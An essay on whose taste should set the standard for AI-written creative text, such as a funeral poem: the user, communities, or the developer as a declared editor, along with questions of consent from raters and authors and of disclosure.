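A model trained on the public's votes would probably write eight rhyming lines telling the mourners that the father is at rest and still watching over his garden. Most of the sixty people would find the poem comforting, and all of them could follow it. It would also suit nearly any father with a garden. That matters less here than in fiction because each family hears its poem once, although a funeral director would hear many like it and tire of them sooner.

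### The person who asked

Hume concedes that some differences of taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and people choose a favourite author as they choose a friend. He thinks no standard can settle such disputes. If he is right, a developer has little reason to overrule the user, who also knows what the work is for.

The daughter's judgement ought to count because she asked for something to read aloud, and she knew the man. Kant would call her a poor judge of beauty this week, but beauty wasn't what she was asked to judge. He excludes any judgement in which the judge has a personal stake, because a stake can sway judgement much as hunger makes all food taste good.

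A policy trained on her earlier choices might write a dry, funny poem about someone who was never late in thirty years and would have wanted this service to finish on time. She might love it, but her aunt, who also has to listen to it, might not.

Following a user's choices has a larger drawback over years of reading, because a model that predicts her choices from her past ones has no information about tastes she hasn't yet formed. C. Thi Nguyen came to rap after somebody pointed out that nearly all the writers and musicians he owned were white. It took effort, but rap became one of the great aesthetic pleasures of his life. Celine Nguyen learned of some of her favourite music through the girlfriend who baked. She also doubts that anyone could acquire an ideal taste from approved lists, because people learn from things that seem irrelevant at the time. Her example is June Huh, who left high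 school to write poetry and later won the Fields Medal in mathematics.

Users can ask for something unfamiliar, but they need some idea of what they are missing. A better starting point is the philosopher Anthony Cross's view, reported by C. Thi Nguyen, that conversation about art often works by giving people reasons to look again. A model could write one poem to the user's taste and another outside it, with a sentence about what to listen for. However, if the reward depended only on which poem the user picked, the model would soon learn to stop offering the unfamiliar one. The developer would have to reward the offer itself, or ask the user again after she had spent time with both poems.

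The user has a stronger claim to be the judge of this poem than of everything she reads in a lifetime, because the week of a funeral is a bad time to broaden anyone's taste.

### Many communities, each with its own standard

Taylor and colleagues, who audited the LAION predictor, think any single number for aesthetic quality will be deeply flawed, so they did not recommend building a better universal scorer. They prefer measures that describe an image without prescribing how images should look. In their view, a model that measures photorealism is harmful only when developers treat photorealism as a goal for all images.

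They find the beginnings of this approach in the photography-contest data that trained the predictor. The people who collected the data had grouped contests into 14 photographic styles, such as motion blur and long exposure. They also mention Hunyuan-DiT, an image generator that Tencent designed to understand Chinese visual elements better. If developers worked this way, artists could choose a model that suited their tradition, and outsiders could see which values it reflected.

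The model would need information about which tradition the funeral follows. A Catholic service might call for a prayer for the dead man's soul, which a humanist service would leave out.

But suppose the father left the Church at thirty and his sister never did. Somebody has to decide which community the poem belongs to, and every grouping raises the same problem. Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem in their audit, which used the Metropolitan Museum's departments. One department combines Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, a grouping they trace to the colonial category of "primitive art". Philosophers who take aesthetic diversity seriously also disagree about how to understand it. In *The Geography of Taste*, four of them each defend a different account.

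A community's standard may also mainly reflect the judgement of its gatekeepers. C. Thi Nguyen remembers a long-time rap listener dismissing the first rap album Nguyen loved. He adds that a poor and marginal expert on obscure board games could look down on a wealthy museum-goer who likes Monopoly.

Developers can avoid some of this by classifying texts instead of people. A scorer can check whether a poem rhymes, speaks to the dead or mentions God, and users can choose among these features without anyone assigning them to a group. Somebody still has to choose which features to measure, and which to use by default when a user asks only for a short poem. Taylor and colleagues also think companies have little incentive to cooperate, because admitting that different models suit different purposes would undermine a company's claim to have the best model.

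### The developer as a declared editor

A developer could openly adopt its own standard of quality instead of looking for a neutral one. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby tells Celine Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from works of criticism to people's ratings of responses. If he is right, every model reflects somebody's taste rather than a neutral standard, and a developer can only choose whether to acknowledge its own part in shaping that taste.

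An editor can also make changes that a vote would probably prevent. Gordon Lish cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length, and Celine Nguyen credits those cuts with helping to make Carver a literary legend.

A developer that openly prefers plain writing might rule out angels in memorial poems, require at least one fact about the dead person, and have the model ask for one if the user gives none. The daughter would get a short, plain poem about a punctual man and his tomatoes. Anyone who disliked the approach would know that the developer was responsible for it.

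Lish's career also shows the danger. He taught writing, and the critic Sven Birkerts complained that almost all of Lish's followers produced slight, fragmented work. Lish could influence only the writers he taught or edited, and a writer he rejected could try another editor. A popular chatbot writes for hundreds of millions of people, and its preferences also reach people who never chose it, through the essays, emails and eulogies they read.

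Competition limits this to some extent. Clark and colleagues found that models differ notably in how often they use hard-to-read constructions, so there is more than one house style. Celine Nguyen also observes that a dominant taste usually provokes a backlash. But in the study of website and app designs, the designs by different companies' models were much more like one another than like those by human designers, so a choice of companies may offer less variety than it seems to. A single developer could offer several declared editors, each with a consistent taste, and let users switch between them so that no one editor shaped everything the model wrote.

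### The people who supply the standard

Whichever answer a developer prefers, the standard depends on work by other people, who may not have agreed to its use. Taylor and colleagues found that consent varied across the LAION predictor's training data. The volunteers who made and rated the AI-generated pictures had agreed to the use of both the pictures and the ratings. The people who rated the web images probably knew that their ratings would go into a dataset, but the images' creators had not consented. Members of the photography site had not agreed to the use of their pictures or votes.

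Those members also have another grievance, because the predictor used their votes on contest themes as judgements of images in general. Even raters who are glad to help could object to being credited with judgements they never made.

Writers and artists whose work serves as an anchor have more to lose. Training rewards the policy for matching or beating their work, and it may then compete with them. Qian reports in *Prove You're Human* that AI is displacing illustrators in China after learning from their pictures, under rules that are strict about what AI produces but lenient about what it learns from.

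Payment addresses part of the complaint. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay a group of authors $1.5 billion for taking copyrighted books from shadow libraries. Celine Nguyen puts this at about $3,000 for each of at least 482,460 books. A flat payment compensates for copying but not for influence, because an author would receive the same sum whether a developer used her book as a model of good prose or as one file among half a million.

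Treating raters fairly doesn't make their standard a good one. A developer could pay every rater well and still train on poor judgements, or exploit people whose judgement was excellent. Supplying the standard also doesn't give people control over it. The novelists whose books Meta used to learn its rubrics died long ago, so they can't object if a rubric misses what they cared about.

### Disclosure, challenge and exit

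A good standard can also be illegitimate, if a developer imposes it on people who have no way to discover or challenge it. A legitimate process doesn't guarantee a good standard either, since a company could publish its rubric, put it to a vote and still train a model that writes bad poetry.

To judge whether a standard suits them, people need to know who supplied the judgements, which question those people answered, and what the developer did with the answers. LAION was an open project, yet Taylor and colleagues' only source for how its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had made the predictor was a video that search engines don't index. In it, he admits that he can no longer find some of his code. One of the three sets of ratings had a single sentence of documentation and 40 downloads in the month before Taylor and colleagues wrote. They describe it as public in theory and private in practice.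 Commercial developers can be even vaguer. Stability AI disclosed only that it had trained a 2024 image generator on a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered public data.

Disclosing the standard is of limited use unless people can also argue with it. Celine Nguyen finds the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant more persuasive than Bourdieu's theory. Arendt held that people cannot prove their judgements of taste to others and can only try to persuade them. A bare score gives people no reasons to consider. A reader who thinks a model undervalues rhyme can argue with a published criterion or an editor's stated reasons, if someone at the company has the power to change them. A judge model's own explanation is a weaker basis for argument, because it may not describe what determined the verdict.

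Users whose judgement doesn't set the target can switch to another model or ask for a different style. That protects them only if the alternatives differ, and it doesn't protect people who never chose the model, such as a writer whose book is used as a scoring anchor or a relative listening to a speech the model wrote.

The people listening may also care whether a person wrote the poem. In *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty*, the journalist Afra Wang (2026) recalls reading Joan Didion's memoir of her husband's death. Didion gives away his suits but keeps his shoes because he would need them if he came back. Wang valued the book as a record of another mind at work. She thinks AI text feels like a betrayal because readers expect a person behind the words and find nobody there.

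Choosing better judges can't answer that complaint, since it would apply even if every word of the poem were right. The daughter can partly answer it herself. If she tells the model about the gloves her father left on the dashboard, chooses the poem because it sounds like him, and tells people how she got it, then somebody does vouch for the words. The congregation can decide how much the rest of the complaint matters.
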